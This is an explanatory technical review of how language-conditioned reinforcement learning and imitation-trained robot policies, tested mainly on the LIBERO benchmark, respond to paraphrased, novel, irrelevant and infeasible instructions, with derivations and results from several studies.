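# How language-conditioned reinforcement learning policies respond to unseen and infeasible instructions

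## What a language-conditioned policy is and how it is trained

A language-conditioned policy is a trained controller that chooses actions based on its observations and a command in words. It may move a robot arm, drive a simulated household robot or walk an agent through a virtual room. The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning (RL), a form of trial-and-error training in which actions that lead to higher reward become more likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) calls RL language-conditional when the command is part of the task itself, and language-assisted when text such as a game manual helps an agent that could do without it.

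Training covers a limited set of commands, but users also reword requests, ask for things nobody demonstrated, or name objects that are in another room. The network still produces some action for each of these inputs, and it takes an experiment to find out which one.

### Observation, command, action

Much of the recent evidence uses *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that includes a simulated kitchen. In the kitchen, a robot arm is at a table that holds a bowl, a plate, a wine bottle and some cream cheese, with a stove, a cabinet and a wine rack within reach. The robot has learned ten commands, including "put the bowl on the plate" and "turn on the stove".

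The survey *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a language-conditioned policy as a map from a state s and an instruction l to a probability distribution over actions. At each step, π(a | s, l) is the probability that the robot takes action a given s and l. Strictly, s should be the full state of the world, but the robot has only camera images and readings from its joints and gripper, so Liu and colleagues let s stand for the history of observations so far.

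What counts as an action varies between policies. In LIBERO, an action is seven numbers that set the hand's movement, its rotation and the gripper (*Encoded but Not in Control*, 2026). Many current policies output a chunk of such actions at once. The compact policy CoRP, described in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), carries out twelve actions in LIBERO before it takes a new observation. *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks* (Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a household robot policy, LLaRP, that picks from 70 ready-made skills, such as pick(apple) or open(fridge). LLaRP cannot fumble a grasp, so it fails mostly by choosing the wrong skill, whereas a policy that outputs hand movements can also choose the right object and drop it.

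### How a command becomes a vector

A neural network computes with numbers, so software first splits the command into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each. What the policy can do with a word that was not in its training instructions depends largely on where these numbers come from.

An agent can learn its word vectors from the task alone. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) trained agents by RL in a simulated room. One of their baselines gave each word its own index and a vector, which the agent learned from reward along with the rest of the network. If "pillow" occurs in the training commands and "cushion" does not, the agent never learns a useful vector for "cushion" and has no more information about its meaning than about that of a nonsense word.

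Hill and colleagues' main method, SHIFTT, uses vectors from BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. In the simplest version of SHIFTT, BERT turns each word piece into 768 numbers that depend on the surrounding words. The agent averages these over the command, joins the average to the output of its vision network, compresses the result to 128 numbers and passes it to a memory network that chooses among 26 actions. Hill and colleagues kept BERT's weights frozen because the long RL training would otherwise have fitted them to the narrow language of the training commands. Because of BERT's earlier training, the vectors for "cushion" and "pillow" can be similar before RL training begins. The layers that turn the vectors into actions still learn only from the training commands, so this similarity helps the agent follow commands with new words but doesn't guarantee that it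 will.

LLaRP's policy includes a whole language model. The policy converts the command into token vectors and each camera image so far into one vector of the same length, and the frozen language model processes the combined sequence. A small trained module then maps the language model's output to a distribution over skills. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a similar robot policy, built on a pretrained vision-and-language model and trained to output actions.

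CoRP uses a very small pretrained text encoder, which Chen and colleagues chose because the benchmark's instructions are short and come from a closed set. The instruction's vector adjusts a set of queries that select 48 tokens from each camera view, so the instruction influences which parts of the image reach the action generator.

### Two training objectives

Suppose there are K training commands l₁, …, l_K. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over them:

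J_RL(π) = (1/K) Σₖ E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, lₖ) ]

Here r is the reward at step t, γ is a discount factor that gives earlier rewards more weight, and the expectation is over the episodes that the policy produces under command lₖ. *DAIL* (2025) gives the general form, in which commands are drawn from a probability distribution; the plain average is the case where all K commands are equally likely. The reward can be simple. In one of Hill and colleagues' tasks, the agent earned +1 when the named object came to rest on the named piece of furniture, and a wrong placement ended the episode with no reward.

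Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. With Dₖ as the recordings for command lₖ, the policy should minimise

J_IL(π) = (1/K) Σₖ E[ Σₜ −log π(aₜ | sₜ, lₖ) ]

where the observations and actions now come from Dₖ. The loss is small when the policy gives high probability to what the demonstrator did. Many recent policies replace the logarithm with flow matching. In CoRP's version, training blends a demonstrated chunk of actions with random noise, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration. To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in ten small steps.

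Liu and colleagues defined a return objective for LIBERO but trained by imitation, because RL is hard when the only reward is a binary signal of whether the goal holds. Most large robot policies are also trained by imitation. The systems most relevant here are grouped below by training method. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) documents how π0.5 was trained, and Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) list the origins of several of the others in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*.

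| System | Source of the command's representation | Training of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFTT | Frozen BERT, in some versions with a learned layer on top | RL only, on template commands |
| LLaRP | Frozen large language model | RL only, on 150,000 instructions |
| CoRP | Small pretrained text encoder, fine-tuned | Imitation |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Pretrained vision-language model | Imitation, fine-tuned on LIBERO demonstrations |
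| π0.5 | Pretrained vision-language model | Imitation on varied robot data, with web data alongside, then LIBERO demonstrations |
| GR00T N1.7 | Pretrained vision-language model | Imitation, then LIBERO demonstrations |
| SmolVLA, Evo-1 | Compact pretrained vision-language models | Imitation, in versions tuned for LIBERO |

Some developers continue with RL after imitation, which changes the second stage and leaves the text encoder's origins as they were.

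Both formulas sum over the same K commands and have no term for any other string, so to that extent results from imitation learning also apply to RL. They are less safe to apply where they depend on what the demonstrations contain. For example, Jang and colleagues point out that a demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and that some data pipelines also remove the motionless steps, so the policy is never trained on examples of holding still. An RL agent does try standing still while it explores, but it is rewarded for this only if the designer included commands for which standing still is correct.

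### The LIBERO benchmark

Liu and colleagues designed LIBERO to study how robots learn one task after another, and robotics researchers now use it as a general test. It has 130 tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations. *DIVA* (2026) describes the usual selection of 40 tasks, divided into four suites of ten called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Each task's file contains one fixed command string and a goal that the simulator can check, such as On(bowl, plate). In the standard test, the robot receives exactly the string it trained on.

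The suites demand very different things of language. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, parsed the task files and arrived at this structure:

| Suite | Scenes | Goals | What the command has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | Ten different goals | The goal itself |
| Spatial | 1 | Always the bowl on the plate | Which of two identical bowls |
| Object | 10 | Always some object into the basket | Which object |
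| Long | 9 | Ten different goals, mostly of several steps | Little, since the scene fixes the task |

The kitchen robot example belongs to the Goal suite. Its ten tasks share one scene, so the robot can't determine from the camera image whether to move the bowl or turn on the stove. The entry for Object overstates how much that suite depends on the command to identify the target object. Xie and Alanwar (2026) note in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that each Object task pairs its target with its own set of distractors. A policy that has learned which groceries appear together can therefore identify the one to fetch from the image alone.

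Chen and colleagues measured how well a policy can infer the task from the scene alone by retraining CoRP without language input. Success on the Goal suite fell from 95.8% to 9.2%, about what random choice among ten tasks would give. On the other three suites, success fell by at most 11.2 points, which shows that a policy can score well on them without instructions. A policy that receives instructions but ignores them would therefore go largely unnoticed on those suites.

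### Five kinds of command and the right response to each

After training, the kitchen robot can be given five kinds of command. Jang and colleagues used all the examples below in this same scene, except the one for the new feasible goal.

| Kind of command | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Training instruction: the exact string paired with a task in training | "put the bowl on the plate" | Do the task |
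| Paraphrase: a different wording for the same task | "place the bowl onto the plate" | Do the same task |
| New feasible goal: a task outside training that the robot could carry out here | "put the cream cheese on the plate" | Do the new task |
| Irrelevant command: text that specifies no task in the scene | "the sky is blue" | Stay still, or ask what the user wants |
| Infeasible command: a meaningful request that this robot cannot carry out here | "open the refrigerator door" | Decline or ask, and do nothing else instead |

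The empty string counts as an irrelevant command. A command can be infeasible because the object is missing, as with the refrigerator, or because the robot can't perform the action, as with "paint the cabinet red".

Which of these kinds a command belongs to depends on the scene and the robot as well as the wording. If a refrigerator with a handle is placed within the arm's reach, "open the refrigerator door" becomes a new feasible goal, even though the command is the same. A filter that reads only the text therefore cannot always sort commands correctly.

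Some cases are debatable. Jang and colleagues hold that the robot should not start when told to "do something", although a user who says that has arguably permitted any harmless action. Szot and colleagues have a test set in which a stray remark about a pear precedes a request to put an apple in the fridge. They sensibly count it as a test of paraphrase, since the remark doesn't change the request and the robot should still carry it out.

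Published tests tend to cover only some kinds of unseen or infeasible instruction. Szot and colleagues test paraphrastic robustness (the same behaviour under new wording) separately from behaviour generalisation (new behaviour for a new kind of task, such as putting away *all* the apples when training covered at most two objects). But they used a solver to check that their generated instructions were feasible, so their test doesn't show whether their policy, LLaRP, would decline an infeasible one. Jang and colleagues test paraphrases, irrelevant text and infeasible requests, but no new feasible goals. A robot that refused every unfamiliar sentence would do well on the irrelevant and infeasible commands, even though it couldn't carry out any new task.

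### Calibrated generalisation

Calibrated generalisation means that a policy does the same thing for a paraphrase, does something new for a new feasible goal, and declines or asks when it cannot follow the command, and that its confidence matches its chance of being right. For example, of the commands to which it responds with 80% confidence, it should get about 80% right. When the kitchen robot is unsure whether "put it over there" means the rack or the plate, its confidence should drop, and below some level it should ask.

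A success rate on training instructions cannot measure this. Suppose one robot stores the ten training instructions in a table, runs the matching task when it finds a match, and puts the bowl on the plate for every other input. A second robot has equally good motor skills but responds correctly to all five kinds of command. Both robots get the same score on the ten training instructions.

The table-lookup robot is closer to real systems than it may sound. Liu and colleagues replaced the task descriptions with labels such as "Task 5", fed those to BERT, and found no significant difference in how well their policies learned. They attribute this to the sentence vectors serving only to tell the tasks apart. The comparison used the Long suite, where the scene already determines most of the task, so the policies needed little information from the label. They would have needed more from it in the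 Goal suite, but even there ten distinct labels would in principle be enough to tell ten tasks apart.

Scores on the standard test are also close to the maximum. *NF-VLA* (2026) reports success in 1,967 of 2,000 episodes, and CoRP, with 48.9 million parameters, reaches 97.0%, level with the seven-billion-parameter OpenVLA-OFT. With scores this high, the test can hardly distinguish between policies at all, let alone by how well they understand language.

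Running the same test with new commands solves only part of the problem. As Jang and colleagues observe, a robot that doesn't complete the designated task may have held still, attempted the task and failed, or completed a different one, and the success rate is zero in each case. "The sky is blue" designates no task, so the useful measurements are whether the arm moved and whether it completed anything. Testing whether a policy's confidence is calibrated also requires failures. A policy that assigned 98% confidence to every response would look almost perfectly calibrated on the training instructions, but it would assign the same 98% to "open the refrigerator door".

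## What reward teaches about commands outside training

RL makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the policy's average in the same situation. The difference is the advantage, A(s, a, l) = Q(s, a, l) − V(s, l), where Q is the expected return after action a and V is the expected return before the policy has chosen. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *π_RL*, give the standard rule for changing the policy's parameters, known as the policy gradient. For K equally likely training commands it becomes

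∇J = (1/K) Σₖ E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ, lₖ) A(sₜ, aₜ, lₖ) ]

Each ∇ log π gives the direction of parameter change that makes the sampled action more likely. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm in most of the experiments below, follows this rule but limits how far a single update can change the policy.

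### A command that training never samples

Like the objective it comes from, this gradient has no term for an unseen command such as "the sky is blue". The robot's response to it can still change during training, because all commands share the policy's parameters. After a small update of size η, the log-probability of an action under an unseen command l* changes by about

Δ log π(a | s, l*) ≈ η ∇ log π(a | s, l*) · ∇J

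The dot product measures how much the updates for the training commands also affect the response to the unseen command l*. If the policy had separate parameters for every command, the dot product would be zero and training would not change the response to l*. If the policy ignored its command, every update would apply to l* in full.

Real policies fall somewhere between, as a toy example shows. Suppose a policy can move the bowl or turn on the stove, and it scores each option by taking the dot product of a learned weight vector and the command's vector. The bowl command has the vector (1, 0) and the stove command (0, 1). Starting from zero, training gives the bowl option the weights (c, −c) and the stove option (−c, c), and c grows as training continues. No reward ever involved the sentence "the sky is blue", but if the text encoder maps it to (0.3, 0.2), the two options score 0.1c and −0.1c.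 A softmax converts these scores to probabilities, so as training continues, the robot goes from moving the bowl 73% of the time when c = 5 to 98% of the time when c = 20.

Adding a stop option to the toy policy doesn't help. Stopping earns no reward under either training command, so training lowers its score for both, and therefore for the sky sentence too.

### An infeasible command that never earns reward

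Suppose that training does include "open the refrigerator door" in the kitchen without a refrigerator, and that only success earns reward. Every episode returns zero, so Q and V are zero too, and no action, including standing still, has an advantage over any other.

In practice, the algorithm has to estimate advantages, usually by subtracting a baseline b(s, l), a guess at the return, from the return it observed. A wrong guess makes individual updates non-zero, but they cancel on average:

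E[ ∇ log π(a | s, l) (0 − b(s, l)) ] = −b(s, l) Σₐ π(a | s, l) ∇ log π(a | s, l) = −b(s, l) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s, l) = 0

The last step works because the action probabilities always sum to 1, and the result holds for any baseline that does not depend on the action. The expected gradient therefore does not push the policy toward either stopping or trying, so the robot's response to the refrigerator command again depends on how training on other commands has changed the shared parameters.

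The cancellation is less exact in common versions of PPO, which estimate the advantage partly from a critic, a network that predicts V. In π_RL, each step contributes r + γV(next state) − V(current state) to the estimate. A critic that has learned from cabinet commands that a hand on a handle usually leads to reward may predict the same under the refrigerator command. The estimated advantage of reaching for the cabinet's handle is then positive even though r is always zero. This bias fades once the critic learns that the refrigerator command never yields reward. Its prediction of zero would then be useful for deciding when to decline, but the objective does not train the policy to use it.

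Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026), in *SynthDemo-RL*, encountered the zero-reward problem on tasks that were feasible but that the policy couldn't do. They trained π0.5 by imitation on LIBERO and tested it on 57 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves LIBERO's objects or changes the goals and commands. The policy failed all 50 trials on 27 of the tasks. After they ran PPO on the altered tasks, with a reward for success only and no entropy bonus, the policy had some success on ten of the 27 and still none on the other 17. The ten don't contradict the derivation, because 50 failures don't prove that success is impossible. A policy with a 6% chance of success would fail 50 times in a row about once in 22 tests. A single success is enough to produce a gradient, but an infeasible command never yields a success. When Kingetsu and colleagues first trained the policy on 50 automatically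 generated demonstrations per task, PPO ended with some success on all 27.

### Making stopping count

Three common additions to the objective change the result for infeasible commands. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability evenly over actions. With no other reward, the bonus alone determines the updates, and the best response to the refrigerator command is to act at random. A robot with nine movements and a stop action would then have a 10% chance of stopping at each step. If the designer counts the bonus as part of the return, stopping becomes rarer, because it ends the episode and so rules out later bonuses. With two steps left and no discounting, the best policy for this robot stops with a probability of only 1 in 91.

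A penalty c for every step doesn't change which behavior is best if all episodes run to the same time limit, because every return falls by the same amount. If the robot can end the episode itself, the best response to an infeasible command is to stop at once. But the penalty also applies to feasible commands. If an attempt takes 80 steps and succeeds with probability p, and success gives a reward of 1, the expected return from trying is p − 80c. At c = 0.01, trying is better than stopping at once only if p is above 0.8. A robot that is still learning the task and succeeds less often than that would learn to stop at once.

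A penalty for each step can also encourage an agent to do the wrong task. In Hill and colleagues' simulated room, a wrong placement ended the episode. With such a penalty, an agent without a separate stop action would do best to respond to an infeasible command by quickly making a wrong placement.

The most direct addition is a reward ρ for stopping. For a single decision in which no other action is rewarded, the expected gradient on the stop action's score is ρp(1 − p), where p is now the probability of stopping. The gradient is positive, so training makes stopping more likely. If the robot receives ρ for stopping under any command, it does best to attempt a command only when its chance of success exceeds ρ. If it receives ρ only for stopping under infeasible commands, someone has to label those commands for training.

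Because of the factor p, a policy that almost never stops gets almost no signal. Imitation can produce such a policy, since its data often lack motionless steps. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) discarded actions that barely moved the arm, about a third of those in their planner's demonstrations, because policies trained with those actions included often got stuck.

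### Rewards for partial matches

Because success is rare early in training, designers often reward progress as well. Liu, Gao and colleagues gave a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1.0 for placing it. If the receptacle were missing, the policy would get the highest return by picking up the object and holding it, so it would learn to carry out half of an infeasible command.

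In language reward shaping, a second model scores how well the agent's behaviour matches an instruction, and the designer adds this score to the reward. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn argue in *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (2023) that such models tend to reward partial matches. The models reduce an instruction and a stretch of behaviour to one smoothly varying number, so performing the right action on the wrong object still scores above zero.

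Huang and colleagues tested the effect in three rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Their baseline agent combined PPO with a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar states. They also simulated the scoring by comparing the agent's actions and states with reference trajectories, to separate the effect of partial rewards from the errors of any particular model.

| Extra reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
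| None | 100% |
| Full matches only, in the right order | 100% |
| Partial matches as well, at half the reward | 73.3% |
| Partial matches, in any order | 16.7% |
| Score from a trained model | 16.7% |

When instructions could earn rewards in any order, the agent kept collecting the reward for the final one, "walk left to the door", although it needed a key to get through. Huang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a smaller gap between the return for solving the task and the return for partly matching the instruction, since the useful part of the gradient is proportional to that gap. Language rewards did help a weaker learner, PPO without the curiosity bonus, which failed in all three rooms without them and reached 100% success with rewards for full matches.

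In the game, the agent may eventually find a full match, but an infeasible command has none. If a model gives half marks for opening a cabinet drawer in response to "open the refrigerator door", and the designer simply adds these marks to the reward, then the robot earns the most reward by opening the drawer, since stopping earns zero.

### A correct reward can leave the goal open

Even if the reward is correct in every training episode, the policy may learn to pursue something else that happened to earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as an agent keeping its skills in a new environment but using them for the wrong goal. Under the formal definition, the agent earns little reward in the new environment, but its behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some reward than like the output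 of an unoptimised policy.

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agents learned by PPO from the screen image, on a wide variety of generated levels. When the coin was placed at random in the test levels, the agents generally ran past it to the end. "Go right" and "get the coin" had earned identical rewards in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The agents still missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it had some influence on their behavior.

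Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. With just 2% of such levels, the agents went for the coin far more often in the tests, and larger shares helped further. Results were less encouraging in a maze game, where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese that was at first always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The 2% figure therefore doesn't hold for every task, and neither game involves commands.

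The same ambiguity exists for commands. The kitchen robot earns exactly the same reward on its ten training commands whether it follows the rule "do what the command asks, and stop if that is impossible" or the rule "do whichever of the ten tasks the command most resembles". Later work found a related ambiguity in robot policies trained by imitation. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) report in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that LIBERO pairs each instruction with such a narrow range of movements that a policy can fit the data by using the instruction to look up a familiar movement.

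### Helping a policy tell commands apart

A policy also has to learn which commands differ, and this becomes harder as the number of commands grows. *DAIL* shows this in a grid with ten goal positions, where the instructions are numbers, each assigned to a goal at random. The agent is trained with offline RL, which means it learns the value of actions from a fixed dataset, here 1,024 random trajectories, without trying anything itself. A standard offline method, CQL, did well with fewer than 16 instructions, but its success fell sharply as the number rose towards 512, where each instruction has only two trajectories on average. Doubling the size of the network did not solve the problem.

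DAIL makes two changes to CQL. First, the agent learns the whole distribution of possible returns instead of the average, because two commands can have the same average return but different distributions. For example, a certain return of 0.5 has the same average as an even chance of 0 or 1. Second, DAIL trains the representations of instructions and trajectories together, so that an instruction's vector is similar to those of trajectories recorded for it and dissimilar to those of other trajectories.

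The main test used BabyAI, a grid world with commands such as "open a red door". The tasks, around 6,000 in all, differ in the colour, type and location of objects, and 3,325 of them were available for training. The table gives success rates averaged over all task types.

| Method | Training tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 78.1% | 72.6% |
| CQL with return distributions | 82.2% | 75.1% |
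| CQL with aligned representations | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| DAIL (both) | 89.2% | 81.7% |

The largest gain on unseen tasks was for putting one object next to another, where success rose from 27.6% to 49.1%. But DAIL improved more on training tasks than on unseen ones, so the gap between them widened slightly, from 5.5 to 7.5 points. The method seems to help the agent distinguish commands in general, and unseen ones benefit as a result. In ALFRED, a simulated household with instructions written by people, DAIL reached 92.3% on the training set and 56.8% on the validation set, compared with 87.2% and 50.4% for CQL. Training never includes a command that the agent should decline. The second change uses mismatched instructions, but only to shape the representations, and each one is correct for some other trajectory.

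### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Offline RL was not clearly better than imitation in these tests. A simple imitation baseline reached 74.1% on the unseen BabyAI tasks, slightly more than CQL. RL that learns from new trial and error has done better. Liu, Gao and colleagues compared it with imitation on OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, in a simulated task of picking up an object and placing it on a receptacle. One version learned by imitation from 16,000 planner demonstrations, after which more data did not improve it. The other trained briefly on 140 demonstrations and then with PPO. The training environment used a single template, "put [object] on [receptacle]", with 16 objects and varied tables and positions. All the test commands were feasible.

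| Test | Imitation | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| New phrasing | 67.2% | 89.1% |
| New object | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| Two familiar objects, one named | 61.5% | 75.0% |
| Two new objects, one named | 29.7% | 57.8% |

PPO performs best in every comparison, but only the two-object tests require the policy to use language. In the other tests, the table holds one object and one receptacle, so a policy could ignore its command and still succeed. This includes the test of new phrasing, so the 89.1% result shows that unfamiliar wording rarely disrupts the policy, but not whether the policy understands that wording.

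Dividing each two-object result by the matching one-object result gives a rough measure of how well a policy chooses the correct object, with motor skill largely removed. A policy that picked at random would keep about half of its success. With familiar objects, PPO keeps 80% and imitation keeps 79%. With new objects, PPO keeps 81% and imitation keeps 66%. Trial and error therefore seems to have helped the policy choose among unfamiliar objects, but much of its lead over imitation comes from better handling. This fits Liu, Gao and colleagues' explanation that PPO took the arm through a wider range of positions than the demonstrations did, and that the policy learned to recover from failed grasps.

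Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison with a stronger imitation baseline, trained on only 2,000 demonstrations and stopped early. On the tests grouped as language, which include new objects and receptacles as well as new phrasing, imitation reached 60% and PPO reached 75% after two million steps in the simulator. After one million steps, PPO was at 62%, hardly better than imitation. It reached 76% after one million steps when it was penalised for departing from the imitation-trained policy, with the penalty fading out during training. RL therefore still beat the stronger baseline, but only with enough training, and staying close to the imitation-trained policy at first reduced the amount needed.

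RL can also leave a VLA's existing abilities intact. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that VLAs trained by RL on one task after another kept their ability to do tasks outside that training, and often outperformed a policy trained on all the tasks at once. However, the LIBERO experiments used the Object, Spatial and Long suites, where a policy can score well without using its command.

Chen, Hou and colleagues ran a more demanding test of whether RL improves the response to changed commands. They took a π0.5 policy trained by imitation on LIBERO and trained it further with π_RL. A flow-matching policy like π0.5 doesn't directly provide the log π that the policy gradient needs. π_RL therefore adds random noise at each step as the policy turns its initial noise into an action. Each step then has a known probability, and PPO can use the sum of the log probabilities. They rewarded success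 on the original commands in the original scenes. They then tested the policy on LIBERO-PRO, either with two objects swapped and the command unchanged, or with a new goal and a matching new command.

| Suite | Swapped objects, before RL | After RL | New goal, before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 55.4% | 55.4% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Object | 23.8% | 22.4% | 16.6% | 16.8% |
| Goal | 40.2% | 40.4% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
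| Long | 15.2% | 16.0% | 15.0% | 18.8% |

Success during training rose from about 80% to 88%, while every test result changed by less than four points. This was a single run of 40 PPO epochs, so longer training might have had some effect. But this is the result to expect from the gradient when the reward covers only familiar commands in familiar scenes, where a familiar movement is always correct.

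The results of Liu, Gao and colleagues are compatible with this, because their PPO training changed the object, the table and the positions between episodes. A fixed movement would often have failed, so the reward favoured policies that responded to the object's position. Kingetsu and colleagues' ten rescued tasks are also compatible with it, because their PPO training used the altered scenes and commands themselves.

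## When a policy uses its instruction at all

A policy can succeed without using its instruction if the scene already identifies the task. This is why CoRP lost so little performance on three of LIBERO's four suites when its developers retrained it without language. Whether a policy that does receive instructions uses them is a separate question, and published tests have given opposite results.

### The vision shortcut

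Suppose that each training scene comes with only one command. Whenever the robot sees a basket and a bottle of salad dressing, for instance, the command is to put the dressing in the basket. Some function f then gives the command for every training scene s. Any language-conditioned policy π has a counterpart that never reads its command:

p(a | s) = π(a | s, f(s))

In every training episode the command is f(s), so both policies choose the same actions. They therefore earn the same return in RL and have the same loss in imitation learning, and neither objective favours the policy that reads its command.

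Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, call this a vision shortcut and use conditional entropy to describe when it is available. The entropy H(l | s) measures how uncertain the command remains for someone who has seen the scene. It is zero in the salad dressing example. In LIBERO's Goal suite, where ten equally common commands share one scene, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. This entropy limits the mutual information between command and action, which measures how much the action reveals about the command beyond what the scene does:

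I(l; a | s) = H(l | s) − H(l | a, s) ≤ H(l | s)

The inequality holds because the entropy of a command cannot be negative. If H(l | s) is close to zero, the demonstrations contain almost no evidence that the right action depends on the command as well as the scene.

The bound covers only the pairs of scene and command that occur in training, so Lian and colleagues go too far when they conclude that such data prevent a model from learning any dependence on the command. If a test pairs the salad dressing scene with a command about tomato sauce, the training loss doesn't determine what the policy does. Chen, Hou and colleagues point out that in LIBERO the command, like the scene, usually identifies the task by itself. A policy could therefore fit the demonstrations equally well by learning to select its task from the scene, the command or both.

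### Training a policy without instructions

To test how well a policy can perform using only the shortcut, Lian and colleagues trained a VLA by imitation without giving it the instructions. They compared it with a model that received them, first on 24 simulated household tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark and then on LIBERO.

| Benchmark | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 44.6% |
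| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

As with CoRP, success in the LIBERO results collapses only on Goal. The RoboCasa result shows that a policy can do almost as well on those 24 tasks without any command, but it does not establish whether the model that scored 47.8% used its instructions. To find out, an experimenter has to change the instructions given to a policy that trained with them.

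A third experiment used two large collections of real robot recordings, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal. The vision-only model's training loss was 0.13, compared with 0.08 when instructions were included. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable and take them as a sign that shortcuts exist even in varied data. When they tested the vision-only model in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the recordings, its success rate was close to zero. A model with the same architecture and training data that did receive instructions reached 55.2%. This suggests that the second model used its instructions, since it should also have failed if it had learned to ignore them.

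LangForce itself is a training method that makes the shortcut less attractive. It adds a reward for actions that are more likely under the full policy than under a vision-only one:

log [π(a | s, l) / p(a | s)] = log p(l | a, s) − log p(l | s)

By Bayes' rule, the two sides are equal. The right-hand side is large when the action makes the command easier to guess than the scene alone does. To estimate these quantities, Lian and colleagues insert 64 learned tokens between the vision-language model and the action generator. The model reads its input in order, so tokens placed before the command carry information from the images only, and tokens placed after it carry information from the images and the command. Training uses both orders and rewards the model when the image-only tokens help it predict the command. At test time, the policy uses only the order that puts the command before the tokens.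 Success in SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, which is only indirect evidence that the policy makes more use of its command.

### The evidence that policies ignore language

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs on altered versions of LIBERO's tasks. The alterations covered seven factors, including camera angle, lighting, the robot's starting position and the wording of the command. Rewording the commands lowered success by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. Fei and colleagues suspected that new wording did relatively little harm because the policies made little use of the commands.

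Fei and colleagues tested in two ways whether policies use their instructions. First, they replaced the command with blank text. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite, and they reported a significant drop only on the Long suite. Second, they changed the target object in both the command and the success test, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and in recordings the policies still tended to go for the original object. They concluded that the models behave more like vision-action models, which have no language input.

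Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, reached a similar conclusion about OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, all trained by imitation. In one demonstration, they replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd". The robot followed nearly the same path and put the dressing in the basket. It also reached for the usual spot when the dressing was missing. Zhou and colleagues attributed the policies' high scores on LIBERO to memorised movements and called their robustness to changed instructions illusory.

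The nonsense demonstration involves a single task from the Object suite, where the other groceries can identify the target. A policy could ignore nonsense there and still depend on its command in the Goal suite. The success rate in the changed-target test is also hard to interpret alone, because to fetch the tomato sauce a policy has to use the new command and carry out a movement that nobody demonstrated in that scene. The recordings are better evidence because they show the robot going for the object it would have fetched before the change.

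### A fault in LIBERO-PRO's code

LIBERO-PRO's semantic test rewords the command, and its task test sets a new goal with a matching new command. Chen, Hou and colleagues report that the benchmark writes the new command into the task file, but the released evaluation code takes the command from the file's name, which still contains the original wording. The policy therefore receives the original command in both tests, even though the simulator checks for the new goal in the task test. LIBERO-PRO's maintainers have acknowledged the fault.

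In the semantic test, the faulty code never gives the policy a paraphrase, so a high score isn't evidence of robustness to wording. In the task test, a policy fails if it perfectly carries out the command it receives, so the published collapse under changed tasks isn't evidence that policies ignore new commands. The fault doesn't affect the tests that change an object's appearance or position, since these keep the original command. Zhou and colleagues reported 38% success for π0.5 on the Goal suite with moved objects, and Chen, Hou and colleagues measured a similar 34.2%.

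Chen, Hou and colleagues then repeated the two affected tests with the right commands. The released version of π0.5 kept at least 90.8% success on every suite under reworded commands. Its results on changed tasks were much worse, as were those of GR00T N1.7:

| Suite | π0.5, changed task | GR00T N1.7, changed task |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 53.0% | 51.4% |
| Object | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Goal | 21.2% | 10.0% |
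| Long | 17.0% | 10.2% |

A scripted controller with access to the objects' exact positions completed 90 of 100 changed tasks in the Object suite, so impossible requests don't explain the low scores there. Both policies are poor at new goals, but they succeed too often to be ignoring new commands altogether.

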